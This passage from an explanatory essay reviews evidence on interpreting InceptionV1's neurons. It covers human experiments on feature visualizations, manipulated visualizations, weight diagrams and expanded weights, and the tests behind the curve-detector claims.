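Any one of these would make a bad name as a single small picture. A reader who sees whiskers on 4e:55 and a wheel on the neuron it connects to will look for a reason why a cat detector should excite a wheel detector. The picture is misleading in the same way as a variable called `cat` that sometimes holds a car. The bare number 4e:55 is harder to remember but isn't misleading. Showing several visualizations of the same neuron helps, and researchers often make sets of them for this reason, but a set doesn't fit into a diagram as easily as a single symbol.

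### What people can predict from the pictures

A misleading name for one odd neuron would matter little if the pictures worked well for others. A group based mainly at the University of Tübingen ran a series of experiments to measure how well the pictures work, starting with InceptionV1. Olah and Schubert, whose method the group was testing, answered its questions on the Distill Slack.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people two photographs, one from the top of a neuron's activation range and one from the bottom, and asked which strongly activated the neuron. Participants also saw reference images for the neuron. In one condition these were feature visualizations, including ones made to activate the neuron as little as possible. In another they were photographs with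 very high or very low activations. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The first experiment had 10 participants and the second 23. The share of correct answers depended on the kind and number of reference images:

| Reference images | Feature visualizations | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine high and nine low, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine high and nine low, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
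| One high, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

The margins of error run from two to five percentage points. Participants with no reference images scored close to chance, so the visualizations are clearly informative. But participants did better throughout with the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline. In the first experiment, people were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs when they answered correctly, and more confident.

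The last row comes closest to the overview's use of pictures, since the overview also shows one visualization per neuron. This result suggests that one picture is a weak guide but better than guessing, with participants right about two-thirds of the time rather than half. Readers of the overview have more information than the participants did, because each picture appears with those of related neurons under a family heading. But the experiment made the choice as easy as possible by taking the two photographs from opposite extremes.

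People with experience of such networks did no better than people without it, so inexperience doesn't explain the poor results. The choice of neurons doesn't explain them either. People scored slightly higher on neurons that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had picked out in 2017 as especially interpretable than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

A defender of visualizations could object that the test unfairly favored photographs because it was about photographs. Borowski and colleagues answered that people want to explain how a network handles natural images, so natural images are the right test. That is reasonable, but the claimed advantage of a visualization is that it isolates the cause of a neuron's activity. Dog eyes nearly always appear in photographs with the rest of a dog's face, so someone can predict the right photograph without knowing whether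 the neuron responds to the eyes or to the rest of the face.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of the image. In one copy the patch was where it reduced the neuron's activity most, and in the other where it left the activity highest. Participants had to say which copy activated the neuron more. Someone who knows that a neuron responds to eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

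The experiment used 323 crowd workers, and two of the researchers also took the test as experts. People with feature visualizations chose correctly about 67% of the time. People with photographs, a mixture of photographs and visualizations, or photographs blurred except for the important part scored 66 to 67%. People with no reference images scored 60%, presumably because they assumed that the main object in a photograph matters more than the background. A mechanical rule that always kept the main object visible scored 63%. The experts did only one to six points better than the crowd.

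So visualizations gave people some causal information, but no more than photographs did, and not much more than common sense. But the test used square patches of a fixed size, which can't neatly cover a thin curve or a scattered texture. Zimmermann and colleagues also drew their neurons only from the 3×3 and pooling branches. The curve-related neurons of mixed3b and the black-and-white detectors of mixed3a are all in 5×5 branches, so the sample left out some of the overview's best-understood neurons. Scores varied a good deal between neurons, so these might or might not have scored well above the average.

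The group then asked whether newer networks are easier to interpret. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task with two photographs on 767 neurons from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs worked better than visualizations for every network. No network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, then nine years old, and the newest ones appeared to be harder.

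Researchers had developed and tuned feature visualization mainly on InceptionV1, so the pictures in the Circuits articles are close to the best the method produces. A similar catalogue for another network might well have worse names.

The most damaging result comes from a harder version of the task. The researchers replaced the photographs at the very top and bottom of a neuron's range with slightly less extreme ones, starting with the 99th percentile. Scores with visualizations fell almost to chance. The neurons' activity tailed off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so the harder photographs did not seem to involve a different kind of behaviour. A visualization seems to show what happens at a neuron's extremes and little about its more ordinary activity. The researchers tried this on only two networks, both versions of ResNet-50, so the size of the drop for InceptionV1 is unknown.

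Checking names this way costs surprisingly little. The researchers estimate that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 neurons (a lower count than the thread's) would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At that rate, testing the overview's 1,056 neurons would cost about $3,800.

### Identical pictures, different neurons

All these experiments measure what people learn from the pictures, assuming the pictures are reliable. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption, beginning by building neurons whose pictures misrepresent what the neurons respond to.

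Suppose one neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1 responds to feathers and another to doughnuts. Geirhos and colleagues added a small classifier that distinguished photographs from synthetic images correctly 99.49% of the time. They also added a new neuron that copies the feather neuron when the input is a photograph and the doughnut neuron when it is synthetic. On photographs, the new neuron responds to feathers and ignores doughnuts, but its feature visualization shows a doughnut because the classifier labels every stage of the visualization as synthetic, from the first random noise onwards.

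They did this to the whole last layer at once, giving every neuron in it the wrong picture, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet barely moved, from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the network's connections, they could make a neuron's picture show the Mona Lisa. These results prove that a neuron's picture can be completely unrelated to its behaviour, which matters to a regulator who inspects a company's model by looking at pictures. This is no reason to doubt the overview, since nobody tampered with InceptionV1.

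Geirhos and colleagues followed images through InceptionV1 layer by layer to see whether anything similar happens in an untouched network. Two photographs of cats should activate similar neurons, and a good visualization of the final "cat" neuron should activate many of them too. The researchers scaled similarity so that photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. Through about the first two-thirds of the network, visualizations scored close to 0, so the activations for a synthetic cat differed from those for a cat photograph about as much as a pizza photograph's did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

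Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. The result is strong for the last layer, which they chose because each neuron there should respond to a known class. The overview's pictures come from early layers, where a neuron is only a few steps from the pixels and a picture has much less opportunity to activate it through a different path than natural images do. The result is therefore only weak evidence about the early families, and stronger evidence about the dog-head and car neurons in later layers.

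Their mathematical argument covers every layer. A visualization shows the input that gives a neuron's highest or lowest output, and two very different functions can share both inputs. For example, one neuron's output might equal the brightness of the image, from 0 to 1, while another's stays at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.99 and then rises steeply to 1. A white image maximizes both outputs and a black image minimizes both, so the two neurons' pictures are identical. But at a brightness of 0.9, the first neuron outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.

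Someone who has only the pictures and the two extreme values can guess the midpoint, 0.5, and be wrong by at most 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of reading the pictures can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general, or even for functions that only ever rise. No method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether an image will bring the neuron closer to its maximum or its minimum. Better guarantees are possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

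The pictures can be informative even without guarantees. The proof concerns the worst possible function, and training may rarely produce anything like it. People in the first Tübingen experiment chose correctly 82% of the time. But the brightness example fits the later finding that predictions collapse when the photographs are even slightly less extreme.

### The defence that a name is only a name

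The Clarity team had answered much of this before the first of these experiments appeared. They meant a picture to replace an arbitrary number with a more meaningful symbol, not to capture all of a neuron's behaviour. By that standard, a score of 64% from a single picture is respectable, because the number it replaces would give a score of 50%. The experiments also measured prediction, whereas a name mainly has to be distinctive and easy to remember. Photographs allow better predictions but may be worse symbols, because they include backgrounds and irrelevant objects.

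The defence does not cover the team's use of the pictures as evidence. The team used them this way to sort neurons into families, and Olah and colleagues also argued that a visualization establishes a causal link between a feature and a neuron. If a neuron is put in the curve family because its picture looks like a curve, its name will naturally seem to fit. The boundary detectors show how the team could avoid this circularity. Their pictures suggested that they detected edges and curves, but the team used the weights to correct the label.

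Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using visualizations to explore a network and other methods to confirm what the visualizations suggest. They also advise researchers always to combine the pictures with dataset examples, as Olah and his co-authors had done. Olah's team went much further than that for the neurons they wrote whole articles about, but the labels they gave neurons after a few minutes of study are best read as untested guesses.

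## Weight diagrams: turning a table of weights into a figure

The weights can correct a misleading picture, as they did for the boundary detectors, but only if someone can read them. A neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b has a 5×5 grid of weights for each of the 256 neurons in mixed3a, or 6,400 numbers. *Visualizing Weights*, by Voss and colleagues, explains how the Clarity team turned such numbers into figures. The article grew out of a document Olah wrote to explain the techniques, which the team had used in earlier articles with little comment.

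Researchers had long published pictures of the weights in a network's first layer. Those weights apply to the red, green and blue values of pixels, so each neuron's weights can be shown as a small colour image. Neurons in deeper layers usually have far more than three inputs, and the inputs are other neurons instead of colours. Voss and colleagues were surprised how rarely anyone looked at the weights there. Neuroscientists work hard to map which brain cells connect to which, and even a complete map wouldn't tell them how strong each connection is. People who study artificial networks can read both the connections and their strengths directly from the weights. As far as Voss and colleagues knew, nobody before the Circuits project had worked out a meaningful algorithm from the weights between hidden layers.

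*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) had already applied many of these techniques to activations, which are the outputs of neurons on a particular image. Unlike activations, weights don't change from image to image, so a weight diagram can suggest what the network would do with an image nobody has tried, provided the reader knows what the neurons it connects respond to.

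### From an array to a labelled grid

The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, so it takes four numbers to look up one weight:

W[x, y, input channel, output channel]

Here x and y give a position relative to the neuron's own, such as one step up and one to the left. The input channel is a neuron in the earlier layer, and the output channel is a neuron in the later one. Fixing both channels reduces the four dimensions to two, x and y, so the weights can be drawn as a grid.

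The car neuron in mixed4c, with windows above and wheels below, is a convenient example. These weights are invented, and the grids are smaller than many of the real ones:

```
windows to car        wheels to car
 2   3   2            -1  -1  -1
 0   1   0             0   1   0
-1  -2  -1             2   3   2
```

The 3 in the left grid means that a window detector firing just above the centre adds three times its output to the car neuron's total. A window detected just below the centre lowers the total, because a car's windows are usually above its wheels.

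The team replaces each number with a coloured square, using one colour for positive weights, another for negative ones, and stronger shades for larger weights. On its own, the left grid shows only that the neuron responds to something near the top. The team then adds feature visualizations of the input and output neurons, which let the reader see that the grid describes a car detector responding to windows near the top.

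The pictures serve as variable names here too, and Voss and colleagues extend the comparison, likening the weights to the machine instructions of a compiled program. A later essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread puts a similar comparison in a table. Software produces the pictures automatically, but if one gives the wrong idea of a neuron, every weight diagram that includes it will repeat the mistake, however accurate the grid is.

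One grid shows one input, so the team usually draws several side by side in the same format, an arrangement called small multiples. This lets a reader see at once, for example, that one of the two car grids is nearly the other upside down. For two related families, such as the early and later curve detectors, the team draws a table of grids with one family along each side.

The other way to slice the array is to fix the position and the output neuron, which leaves one weight for each input neuron. At the top centre of the invented example, these weights are 3 for windows and −1 for wheels. Feature visualization works on any weighted combination of neurons, so the team can use it to make an image for each position. For the real car neuron, these small images form a grid with window-like features above wheel-like ones.

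This gives a quick overview of thousands of weights. It works less well if a position responds to two very different things, because a single image can't show them as alternatives. The separate grids take more space but keep the two apart.

### Three colours for hundreds of inputs

The simplest technique in the article reduces all of a neuron's inputs to three and draws them as red, green and blue. It doesn't need any feature visualizations. Voss and colleagues put it near the beginning because they think interpretability methods often aren't adopted when they are hard to use.

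The reduction uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a large table as the product of two much smaller ones with no negative entries. Because many weights are negative, the team has to use a one-sided version, which allows negative entries in one of the smaller tables.

Suppose the car neuron has two window detectors and two wheel detectors as inputs. This invented table has one row for each height in the grid, and all its entries are positive to keep the arithmetic short:

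| Position | Window A | Window B | Wheel A | Wheel B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Every row of the table can be built from two patterns, a window pattern (2, 1, 0, 0) and a wheel pattern (0, 0, 1, 2). The top row is twice the window pattern, the middle row is the sum of the two, and the bottom row is three times the wheel pattern. If red stands for windows and blue for wheels, the top of the grid is red, the middle purple and the bottom blue.

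The fit is exact here because the numbers were chosen to make it exact. A real neuron's three recipes only approximate its weights, but they turn the 6,400 numbers of a mixed3b neuron into 25 coloured squares. A clear pattern in the squares is a sign that the neuron has learned something with a definite spatial arrangement. Readers can't tell from the colours alone what it has learned, since red might stand for windows, fur or a mixture of both.

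To see what each combination of neurons represents, the team can make a feature visualization of it or list the neurons that contribute most to it. This works especially well when a family of neurons shares the same few combinations, as the high-low frequency detectors do with one for fine detail and one for smooth areas.

Weight banding, the horizontal stripes in the last convolutional layer, is easy to see in these coloured grids. Stripes in one neuron would be unremarkable, but they appear throughout the layer, and *Weight Banding* compares this to how muscle looks different from other tissue under a microscope. The assignment of red and blue to the recipes is arbitrary, so Petrov and colleagues used a rule of thumb to keep the colours consistent across neurons. That could affect how uniform the colours look, but it wouldn't create stripes in a grid that had none.

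A stripe means that a neuron's weights change with height but hardly at all from left to right. The stripes may preserve vertical position through the final pooling. AlexNet fits this hypothesis because it has neither the pooling nor the stripes. The weights of its next layer vary strongly with height, so the network can use vertical position directly.

The experiment that removed the pooling also changed the number of parameters. The final convolutional layer of the simplified network has 7×7 positions, and without pooling the last layer needed a separate weight for each of them. That gave it 49 times as many parameters, and the network overfitted (it fitted its training photographs too closely). The stripes could have vanished because the pooling was gone or because the network overfitted.

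Petrov and colleagues also tried averaging each row while keeping the rows separate. This preserved vertical position with only seven times as many parameters, and the stripes again disappeared from the last convolutional layer, as the hypothesis predicts. But they appeared clearly in the layer before it, which surprised Petrov and colleagues. No one has yet explained why the stripes moved back a layer.

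### Multiplying through a bottleneck

So far, each weight has connected an input neuron directly to an output neuron. Many of InceptionV1's neurons have an extra step in between, called a bottleneck. A 1×1 convolution first reduces the previous layer to far fewer channels, and a 3×3 or 5×5 convolution then takes those as input.

Bottlenecks save computation. The 5×5 branch of mixed3b has 96 neurons, and connecting them directly to the 256 neurons of mixed3a would take 256 × 96 × 25 = 614,400 weights. If a bottleneck first reduced the 256 channels to, for example, 32, the two steps together would need about 85,000 weights.

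Squeezing so much information into a few channels tends to make them polysemantic, so a diagram of the weights from the bottleneck would have input neurons with no clear name. The team jumps over them by multiplying the two sets of weights together. If A holds the weights into the bottleneck and B the weights out of it, the expanded weight from input i to output o is

E[x, y, i, o] = Σⱼ A[i, j] × B[x, y, j, o].

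The expanded weight from i to o is the sum, over every bottleneck channel j, of the product of the two weights on the route through j. In matrix notation, if the first step computes h = W₁x and the second computes y = W₂h, the expanded weights are W₂W₁.

The formula leaves out the ReLU that sets negative totals to zero between the two steps. Olah and colleagues acknowledge this, but say it is often useful to treat the pair as one set of weights. A diagram that seems to show a single step from mixed3a to mixed3b may therefore be a simplification, as it is for the curve detectors and the black-and-white detectors, which are both in 5×5 branches.

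Some other neurons take the strongest response in a small region, an operation called max pooling, before applying a single weight. For these, the team draws the same weight at every position in the region. The grid looks uniform because of the pooling, not because the neuron learned a spatial pattern.

The team can multiply weights through several full layers in the same way. Neuron 3b:208 responds to black and white in the centre of its view, and its five strongest inputs from mixed3a are all black-and-white detectors, which colour inhibits. Suppose a colour neuron in conv2d2 has a weight of −2 to one of these detectors, which has a weight of 3 to 3b:208. The expanded weight from the colour neuron to 3b:208 is then −2 × 3 = −6. Adding up all such routes from conv2d2 shows that 3b:208 responds to an absence of colour in the centre, which is hard to see from the mixed3a connections alone.

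The direction of this effect is right, but its size may be wrong. Once one colour has pushed a black-and-white detector down to zero, a second colour can't lower it further. The expanded weights would still subtract for the second colour, because they don't account for activations stopping at zero.

To calculate an expanded weight, the team replaces every non-linear step with the closest linear one, then uses software to compute a gradient, the amount by which an output changes per unit of a small change in an input. In a network with only linear steps, the gradient equals the expanded weight. This means the team doesn't have to multiply the matrices by hand or find out how an unfamiliar model stores its weights.

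Expanded weights across several layers often have smooth, rounded shapes, which Voss and colleagues compare to drawings of electron orbitals. They say their example, the weights from conv2d1 to 3b:268, is typical, and that they don't know how to interpret it. The multiplication may explain why the weights fade towards the edges, but it doesn't explain the shapes inside the grid. Two 3×3 grids in a row give a 5×5 grid with nine routes to the centre and only one to each corner, so the weights near the edges would tend to be weaker whatever the network had learned.

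### When excitation and inhibition cancel

Leaving out the ReLU can make a strong connection disappear. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of 3b:345, a boundary detector that responds to a change between fine detail and a smooth area in either direction. It detects both directions using high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a, some facing one way and some the other.

Voss and colleagues examine neuron 89 in conv2d2, two layers before the boundary detector 3b:345. The neuron strongly affects high-low frequency detectors that feed the boundary detector, so it must matter to it, yet the expanded weights between the two are close to zero.

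A toy version has two inputs, with *a* for the amount of fine detail on the left and *b* for the amount on the right. Two high-low frequency detectors compare them in opposite directions:

h₁ = a − b

h₂ = b − a

The boundary detector adds their outputs after the ReLU, so its total is ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂). For a = 3 and b = 1, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is −2. The ReLU keeps the 2 and turns the −2 into zero, so the total is 2.

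The expanded weight from *a* is the sum of the weights of its two routes. The route through h₁ has weight 1 and the route through h₂ has weight −1, so the expanded weight is 1 − 1 = 0. The routes from *b* also cancel. The expanded weights therefore predict a total of 0 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 0 for this image, and zero for every other image.

Changing *a* slightly reveals what the zero conceals:

| a | b | Total | Total if a rises by 1 |
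|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Detail on the left excites the boundary detector when the left already has more detail than the right, and inhibits the detector when the right has more. The expanded weight adds these opposite effects together, so it is zero. A reader who saw only the blank grid would conclude that the neuron ignores fine detail.

The complex Gabor from the previous section fails in the same way. Its two edge detectors have opposite weights, so its expanded weights cancel to zero at every position. The problem seems fairly common, since it can arise wherever a neuron responds to either of two opposite patterns, and the early layers have several families of such neurons.

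Voss and colleagues mention some better tools. One is the gradient on a particular image, which in the toy example is 1 for the first row of the table and −1 for the second. Another is the best case, the largest gradient that any input can produce, which is 1 in the example. A researcher could also collect gradients from many images and look for groups, of which the example has two. Voss and colleagues left these methods for a future article, but the thread ended two articles later without covering them.

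NMF has trouble with boundary detectors too. In its basic form, it puts high-low frequency detectors facing opposite ways into the same recipe, because the boundary detector uses them in the same way, and the reader has to separate them again to understand it. Recipes are also harder to work with in general. The ReLU acts on individual neurons, so mixtures of neurons are much messier to analyze, and if every neuron has its own set of recipes, it is hard to connect one diagram to the next.

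### A diagram across four layers

Multiplying out the weights of the dog-head circuit in *Zoom In* would cause the same cancellation. The diagram shows each layer instead. InceptionV1 has to distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog and has many neurons for parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues chose a group that handles heads facing left or right.

The diagram shows two mirrored pathways running through three layers, one for each direction a dog's head can face. Each pathway excites its own next stage and inhibits the other's. In the fourth layer, the two pathways meet in neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases", since the network detects the two cases separately and then responds to either.

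The grids also show position. Some neurons in the left and right pathways detect a head together with a neck, and the head excites them only when it is on the correct side. At the final step, the regions of excitation extend from the centre in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, which lets the snouts converge on the same point.

Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced a design that depends on how the eyes, fur and snout are arranged, since detecting them in any arrangement would have been simpler. They use the diagram to argue that it did, and their evidence is the signs of the weights and their positions in the grids. A list of the neurons wouldn't be enough, because a network with the simpler design could also contain neurons for eyes, fur and snouts.

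To see why the diagram has to include the middle layers, let L be the evidence for a left-facing head and R the evidence for a right-facing one. If each pathway inhibits the other as strongly as it excites itself, the final neuron's total is ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L), which has the same form as the boundary detector's sum. The total is large when the evidence for one direction is much stronger and zero when the two are equal. This is roughly what Olah and colleagues mean when they say the circuit has some properties of XOR, the logical rule "one or the other but not both". The weights from L and R to the final neuron would again cancel to zero. In the real network the inhibition probably doesn't match the excitation exactly, but even partial cancellation would make the connection look weaker than it is.

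Drawing every layer solves this problem but takes much more space, so the team has to choose what to include. Olah and colleagues say parts of a head also influence the final neurons by more direct routes that bypass the left and right pathways. Readers can't tell from the diagram how much of the detection goes through the part it shows.

A researcher could find out how much the direct routes contribute by cutting the pathways and measuring what remains. Olah and colleagues planned to return to the circuit in a later article and test their account by editing the weights, but none of the nine articles does this. Olah did remove the detector for right-facing heads and necks, which gave good evidence that the right-facing pathway matters but didn't show how much the direct routes contribute.

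### Fifty connections in each direction

The clickable lists of each neuron's 50 strongest connections in the layers before and after are a good safeguard against cherry-picked weights. A fixed rule selects the connections, so the team can't hide a large weight that contradicts its explanation. Readers can also look up neurons that the articles barely discuss, which matters because a researcher can cherry-pick neurons too, and *Visualizing Weights* explicitly leaves aside which neurons to study.

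Checking a longer circuit this way takes a lot of work. To go back two layers, a reader has to open the pages of 50 inputs, each of which has 50 inputs of its own, and compare 2,500 pairs of grids.

For a neuron in mixed3b, 50 inputs are about a fifth of the 256 neurons in mixed3a, and the grids for the other 206 don't appear. Voss and colleagues say that neurons tend to have a long tail of small weights, which at some point becomes impractical to examine. They say they "don't know" how much of the explanation is in that tail.

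Suppose each of the 50 visible inputs contributes 1 to a neuron's total and each of the 206 hidden ones contributes 0.1. The hidden inputs then supply 20.6 of 70.6, or 29%, though each looks negligible. If half of them were negative instead, they would cancel out. A reader can't tell from the size of the weights which case is closer to the truth, because that also depends on which inputs fire together on real photographs.

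The ranking has a related weakness. The team measures the strength of a connection by squaring the weights in its grid, adding them up and taking the square root. By this measure, a 5×5 grid with a single 5 and zeros elsewhere is as strong as one with a 1 in every position. But if the input neuron outputs 1 across the whole grid, the first adds 5 to the total and the second adds 25, and if it never fires, neither adds anything.

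*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) suggests that this concern applies in practice. Turner et al. multiplied out the weights of a one-layer network that predicts the next piece of a text, then estimated how much each expanded weight changes the network's predictions. For samples of these weights, they also measured whether removing them makes the predictions better or worse.

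A weight's size was an unreliable guide to whether it helped, because helpful and harmful weights were scattered across the whole range. For example, the largest weight from the text fragment "IN" to a possible next fragment favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so that weight can only do harm. In other cases the largest weights made sense, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters, which were quite helpful.

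Sorting weights by their effect on the predictions gave a clearer picture than sorting them by size. Turner, Wu and Batson could discard the least effective 70% of the weights with very little loss of accuracy. They also estimated that about 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. A short list of weights could therefore cover most of the helpfulness if it ranks them by effect.

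InceptionV1 is a very different network, so these percentages don't carry over to it, but the cause of the misleading weights may well apply. Turner, Wu and Batson attribute them to the narrow channel that every connection in their model passes through, which prevents the network from setting each expanded weight independently. InceptionV1's bottlenecks are also narrow channels, so some of the large weights in the team's diagrams could be side effects of the same constraint. Testing for this would require running photographs through the network as well as looking at its weights.

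Voss and colleagues hoped that sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, might remove the tail altogether. OpenAI researchers later trained sparse language models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) includes a complete diagram of the circuit that closes a string in computer code with the right quotation mark. The circuit's 12 nodes and 9 connections are enough to do the task almost perfectly.

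This guards against cherry-picking much better than a list of 50 does, but it applies to a network trained to be easy to draw. Voss and colleagues had already called it speculative to generalize from sparse networks to ordinary ones. Turner, Wu and Batson also cite a replication by Drori, who found that such circuits can misrepresent how the model works even when they are small and readable.

Polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret even when every weight is visible. If a neuron and its 50 listed inputs each had five meanings, each weight could represent 5 × 5 = 25 relationships, or 1,250 across the list, and the grids would not distinguish them. Most neurons in the early layers are much simpler, which is one reason the diagrams work best there.

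The car neuron's connections to the next layer are easy to misread. The neuron is a fairly pure car detector, but in the next layer the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this superposition works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph. A reader who follows the car neuron's connections forward will find strong positive weights to dog detectors. Those weights are real, but the reader would naturally take them to mean that cars are evidence for dogs.

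## Curve detectors: the evidence for what ten neurons respond to

The Clarity team named many InceptionV1 neurons after a few minutes' inspection, but Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and four co-authors devoted the thread's entire third article to whether ten neurons in mixed3b detect curves. That article is the thread's standard for proving what a neuron responds to.

Cammarata and colleagues chose curves partly for tactical reasons. In 2020 nearly everybody accepted that the first layer of a vision network contains edge detectors, but many researchers doubted that supposed ear or car neurons really detected ears or cars. Curve detectors fall between these two cases. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, so a researcher can test a neuron on as many as needed, and curve detectors are only a few layers from the pixels. The team thought that convincing sceptics that curve detectors exist, or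 at least finding out exactly where they disagreed, would be a step forward.

The existence of these neurons is a little surprising, since nothing in InceptionV1's training rewarded it for finding curves. Finding curves in ordinary photographs is arguably still an unsolved problem for hand-written computer vision programs.

### Four claims in one label

The photographs that most activate a curve detector visibly contain curves. People disagree about what else the label implies, so Cammarata and colleagues split the label into four claims and tested each.

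| Claim | What it means | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Curves make the neuron fire, not something that tends to appear with curves | Feature visualization, attribution |
| Generality | The neuron responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their size, colour or texture | Synthetic curves |
| Purity | The neuron has no other meaningful function | Photographs labelled by hand at every level of activation, attribution, synthetic angles |
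| Family | The ten neurons together cover every orientation | Joint tuning curves |

Some of the tests took a lot of manual work, so Cammarata and colleagues ran them on a single neuron, 3b:379. They say the same ideas apply to the other nine.

### What causes the neuron to fire

Feature visualization provides the first evidence that curves cause these neurons to fire. Cammarata and colleagues added a term to the optimization that favors images that differ from one another. For a neuron that responds to several different things, like 4e:55, this tends to produce several kinds of image, but for the curve neurons it produced curves every time.

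The images also show bright, opposite colours on the two sides of the curve, and short lines that stick out from it at right angles. Cammarata and colleagues call these lines "combing" and suggest several explanations without favouring any. Wheels have spokes and clock faces have marks around the rim, so useful curves may often come with such lines. The neurons may help to detect fur, or responding to perpendicular lines may just be a convenient way for the network to build a curve detector. "Curve" is therefore a simplification of the ideal stimulus, which is a combed curve between contrasting colours.

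Photographs are harder to interpret, because many of those that excite 3b:379 most are of clocks. The neuron could be responding to the round rim or to something else about clocks. Cammarata and colleagues separated the possibilities with attribution, which divides a neuron's total among its inputs. Each input contributes its own output multiplied by its weight. Here are some invented numbers for a photograph of a clock:

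| Input neuron in mixed3a | Output | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early curve detector, same orientation | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Line detector | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Early curve detector, opposite orientation | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| Detector for small marks on a dial | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 15. The detector for dial marks is the most active of the four inputs but contributes nothing, so in this example the neuron fires because of the rim. The real list has 256 input neurons at 25 positions. To make it readable, the team ran feature visualization on the contributions, ignoring their signs so that inhibitory inputs would also appear. The resulting images trace the curves in the photograph.

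This division is approximate, because the expanded weights leave out the ReLU in the bottleneck. Cammarata and colleagues treat the division as exact because they take the neuron's total to be a linear function of mixed3a's outputs. The contributions are still probably accurate enough to distinguish a rim from a dial.

### Eight hundred photographs, labelled blind

A curve neuron might still respond weakly to something that never appears in its visualizations, and weak responses are much more common than strong ones. The average activation of 3b:379 before the ReLU is about −200. The neuron fires only when this value is positive, which happens in just 11% of cases across the dataset.

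Cammarata and colleagues therefore sampled photographs at random from every level of activation. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the visualization. Weak positive ones came from flawed curves, such as ones that were too flat or slightly turned. Totals near zero came mostly from straight lines, images with no arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation. The most negative totals came from curves turned even further away.

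Nick Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. He used four labels: a curve in roughly the right orientation across most of the image, an imperfect curve with at least one significant defect, an unrelated image with no curve, and an opposing curve. When he and his co-authors compared the labels with the activations, the groups separated cleanly.

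This is good evidence, but Cammarata did all the labelling and knew what he hoped to find. The activations were hidden, so he couldn't adjust a label to fit a number, but he could still have been generous about what counts as an imperfect curve. If a second person had labelled the same images knowing only the four definitions, comparing their labels would have shown how often two people agree. The labels for the strongest activations are probably reliable either way, because those curves are obvious, so the doubt is about the faint curves.

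After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and couldn't tell whether a subtle curve was in the photograph or was an afterimage. Attribution images showed curves in many photographs that he had labelled as having none, and the article suggests that in these cases 3b:379 is a "superhuman curve detector".

That goes further than the evidence. An attribution image multiplies the outputs of earlier neurons by the weights of 3b:379, and the largest of those weights come from early curve detectors, so the image is likely to look curved whatever made the neuron fire. It shows that the earlier curve detectors fired, but not whether a curve was actually there. A better test would add very faint artificial curves to photographs at known places and compare the neuron's hits and false alarms with those of people.

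### Why 55% is the figure that counts

The neuron fires strongly so rarely that strong activations are invisible on a plot of how often each activation level occurs. Most of the images labelled as curves make the neuron fire weakly or not at all, because there are so many more images at those levels.

Cammarata and colleagues argued that counting images gives these cases too much importance. They instead used contribution to expected value, which multiplies each activation level *x* by its probability, *p(x)*. These products sum to the neuron's average output, so each product is how much that level contributes to the average.

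This invented neuron also fires for 11% of images. "Curves" includes imperfect ones.

| Activation *x* | Images per 1,000 | *x* × *p(x)* | Labelled as curves | Part of *x* × *p(x)* from curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 890 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 50 | 90 | 4.5 | 18 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 15 | 3.0 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 600 | 5 | 3.0 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10.5 | 50 | 5.7 |

Only five images in a thousand reach an output of 600, but they account for 29% of the average output of 10.5. Curves account for 5.7 of that average, or 54%. For the real neuron, 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves account for 55%.

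The same table shows why the article has no precision-recall curve, the usual way to report on a detector. Precision is the share of firings that are correct, here 32 out of 110, or 29%. Recall is the share of real curves that make the neuron fire, here 32 out of 50, or 64%. If the 18 "curves" at zero activation were all labelling mistakes, only 2% of the 890 silent images would be mislabelled, but correcting them would raise recall from 64% to 100%. Cammarata and colleagues left out the precision-recall curve because recall would mostly have measured their own labelling errors. This is a reasonable objection to recall but not to precision, which doesn't depend on the silent images. However, their plot of labels at each activation level gives much the same information as precision would.

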